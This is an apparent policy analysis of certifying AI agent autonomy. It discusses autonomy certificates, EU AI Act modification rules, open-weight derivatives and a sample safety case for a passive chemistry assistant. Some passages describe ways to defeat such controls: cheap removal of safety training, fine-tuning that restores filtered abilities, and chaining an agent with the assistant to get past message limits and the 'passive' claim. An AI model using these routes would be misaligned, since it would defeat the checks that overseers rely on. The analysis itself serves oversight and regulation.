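Feng and colleagues propose certifying autonomy separately. A certificate would specify the highest of their five levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would run private tests, then grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

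Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no user available. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it counts as level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user grants or refuses approvals, as at level 4. In later rounds the user also gives advice, and then takes over parts of the work. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needs to succeed.

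This test can't always distinguish a cautious design from a weak model. An agent may need help because its designers made it ask for permission, or because its model keeps getting stuck. Both agents could receive the same level, but a better model would remove the second agent's need for help without any change to its design. Feng and colleagues partly solve this by invalidating the certificate after any change to the agent's specifications or environment. Adding a tool for editing databases, for instance, would require a renewal, though the issuer could speed up renewals for minor updates.

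An autonomy certificate would therefore cover one configuration. It could support a claim that the system has low autonomy as deployed, but it would not establish that the system is passive in the stricter sense that Aguirre's safe harbour requires. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that a level 4 agent may be about as risky as a level 5 agent if a user only has to click "approve".

### Medicine, cars and aviation

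Other industries already certify products that contain machine learning, mostly for a specific use. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes and a particular type of camera. The company tested the program on 900 patients to show how often it was right. It did not have to show that the program could do nothing else, because a program that receives photographs of eyes and returns a short result can do little harm outside its purpose.

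Regulators approve automated driving for stated operating conditions. United Nations Regulation 157 originally covered automated lane-keeping at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the speed limit to 130. The car has to check that these conditions hold before it takes over driving. They limit what the software is permitted to do, and it might well be able to steer on a country road too. The car industry also certifies how engineers work. Its standard ISO 26262 assigns each hazard an integrity level, and higher levels require more rigorous development.

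Aviation comes closest to certifying limited autonomy. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning sorts applications into three levels. At level 1 the system assists a person, at level 2 it works in a team with one, and at level 3 it makes decisions and acts with little or no supervision. The guidance covers only levels 1 and 2. But the agency's levels, much like those of Feng and colleagues, describe how a person and a machine divide the work. An applicant doesn't have to prove that the network could never do more than its level describes.

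Such approvals work because the product changes little after the regulator reviews it. An airline can't freely modify certified flight software, and a hospital has little reason to repurpose an eye test. A general-purpose model has no single intended use, and people modify it all the time. A certificate for a missing ability would have to cover uses the developer never intended, which these approvals rarely do.

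### What happens after a change

Regulators in these industries need a rule for deciding when a changed product requires a new assessment. Under the EU's AI Act, "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or serve as safety components in medical devices, need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the law or alters its intended purpose. Whoever makes the change becomes legally responsible as the provider.

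*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, suggests which changes regulators should examine. Its list includes fine-tuning, new tools, agent scaffolds, revised prompts that unlock new abilities, and weaker filters. Developers can reduce the burden by describing planned changes in the original assessment, as the FDA allows for medical devices.

A change can stay within such a plan and still cause problems in other systems. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses a system that estimates how risky an operation will be. Another system uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetics, and a third uses it to decide when to raise an alarm on the ward. The developer of the risk system recalibrates it with newer data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The other two systems then receive scores unlike the ones their developers tested them on,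 and may perform worse. The combination has changed even though no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

The Act's rule on changes of purpose is even harder to apply to general-purpose assistants. Nobody has assessed them for a particular purpose, so there is no baseline for judging a change. If a company adds tools and planning to such an assistant, the assistant might start screening job applicants as part of a larger task, although nobody deployed it for that. CERRE notes that the rule does not fit this situation well.

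CERRE reports that EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone these high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, in an amendment known as the AI Omnibus. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the same amendment bans "nudification" apps from December 2026.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Separate rules for general-purpose models are already in force. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider. The modification has to cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the European Commission (2025) uses training computation:

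computation for the modification > ⅓ × computation for training the original model

For a model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 10^25 operations. If a modifier can't find out or estimate how many operations the original training took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for one that doesn't.

Restoring a missing ability usually takes far less training computation than the one-third threshold, as the data-filtering experiments showed. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1/600 of the computation needed to reach it. A new scaffold uses no training computation, so it can't reach the threshold however much it improves the model's abilities.

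The wording leaves some room for exceptions, because the threshold is only an indicator and a modification that uses little compute could still change a model's capabilities significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states the rule more strictly: modifiers become providers specifically when they exceed one third. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, adds that the guidelines do not specify whether several small modifications count together.

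A high threshold suits the rule's purpose of sparing ordinary businesses from documenting a model they have only adapted. Even above the threshold, a modifier normally has to document only the modification. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier also has to notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. This suggests that the original developer should foresee the effects of smaller changes, including the fine-tuning that restores an ability.

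European law has one procedure that resembles an inability argument. The developer of a model trained with more than 10^25 operations can try to show that the model nevertheless lacks "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results and details of the tools the model is likely to use. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because a model with safeguards still has the capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument and the facts later change substantially, the developer must notify it again.

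This is a claim about the model itself, but the standard is relative to the leading models. As they improve, a model may no longer count as one of the most advanced even though its dangerous abilities have not changed. The procedure can therefore show that a model is less advanced than the leading ones, but not that it is harmless.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August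 2027 to comply.

### Derivatives of open-weight models

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that an evaluation of an open-weight model does not carry over to its derivatives. Suppose a developer evaluates model A and publishes its weights. Other people fine-tune it, merge it with other models, compress it or build it into agents. They share the results, A₁ to Aₙ, and others modify those in turn. No one has to evaluate these versions before using them, and the original developer may not know they exist.

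Their main evidence is that researchers have repeatedly removed safety training from open-weight models. One team did so for Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. This shows that a test result gives little assurance if the model passed only because it refused to answer.

An evaluation can apply better to modified versions of a model if it includes the modifications. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, they learned something about every derivative that an opponent with similar skill, data and money could produce. But their result does not cover a merger with a stronger model released later, or a much better scaffold. A safety case for an open-weight model therefore has to cover all derivatives that can be made within a stated budget, and it has to include a large enough margin for progress from the start.

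### A safety case for a passive chemistry assistant

Hosting the model makes the problem easier. Suppose a company offers a chemistry assistant that answers questions at expert level, and wants a certificate that the assistant is passive. Customers type questions on a website and receive text. The assistant has no tools, and customers can't fine-tune it or call it from their own programs.

The company has to turn "passive" into a claim that someone could refute. It might claim that, for the next six months, the assistant can't complete a many-step chemical task unless a person directs the work, even if a customer spends up to $10,000 trying to change this. The $10,000 limit replaces the vague phrase "modest modification". The case could then rest on five supporting claims.

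| Claim | Evidence | Events that void it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can only return text to the customer who asked | inspection or proof of the surrounding code; tests of its separation from networks | a new tool or connection |
| Customers can't alter the model or obtain its weights | no fine-tuning service; a security audit with attempted break-ins | customer fine-tuning; a suspected theft of the weights |
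| Staff can't give the assistant more powers without review | two people approve each change; outside auditors can read the records | an unreviewed change; a new model |
| Customers can't automate more than a little of their use | a limit of 40 messages a day; identity checks; attempts by hired testers to control the website with a program | a higher limit; a programming interface; customers who pool accounts |
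| Other agents gain little by consulting the assistant | tests of the best available agents with and without it | a much better agent or scaffold; a demonstration that the assistant makes such an agent succeed |

Auditors know how to check the first three claims, which concern code, security and the company's own procedures. The message limit is weaker than it looks, because it holds one account to 40 steps a day only if a scaffold consults the assistant once per step. A single answer could contain a program that runs a laboratory robot for a week.

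The weakest assumption is that a person will read each answer and decide what to do with it. A customer could instead pass the answers to a general-purpose agent that can order materials and control equipment but is weak at chemistry. The agent would supply the autonomy and the assistant the expertise, as in the experiments where Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together did what neither could do reliably alone. The agent and the assistant would not need a direct connection, because a person could copy text between them without understanding it.

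The company can test this, but the test needs many tasks. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 300 harmless long chemistry tasks by itself and 75 of another 300 with the assistant's help. The measured gain is 5 percentage points. The 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75/300 + 0.20 × 0.80/300) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 points, so the true gain could be as high as 12. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 13,000 tasks in each group. Running the same tasks both ways would help, but the company would still need to decide beforehand how large a gain it would accept.

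An expert assistant may well fail this test, because it has the expertise the agent lacks. In that case, the company should withdraw the claim that the assistant stays passive after modest modification. It could still ask for a narrower certificate that the hosted system takes no actions itself. Neither certificate would cover the risk that a chemist uses the assistant's answers to make a weapon. An inability argument is unlikely to work for that risk, since the assistant is an expert. The company would therefore need a separate case based on its filters and identity checks.

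The case also needs an expiry date, because other companies' agents keep improving even if the assistant never changes. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an agent released six months after the tests could complete tasks about three times as long as the testers' agents could. When the certificate expires, or any of the events in the table occurs, the company should stop calling the assistant passive until a reviewer has approved a new case. If the event also creates an immediate danger, the company can switch the assistant off, provided nobody has copied its weights.
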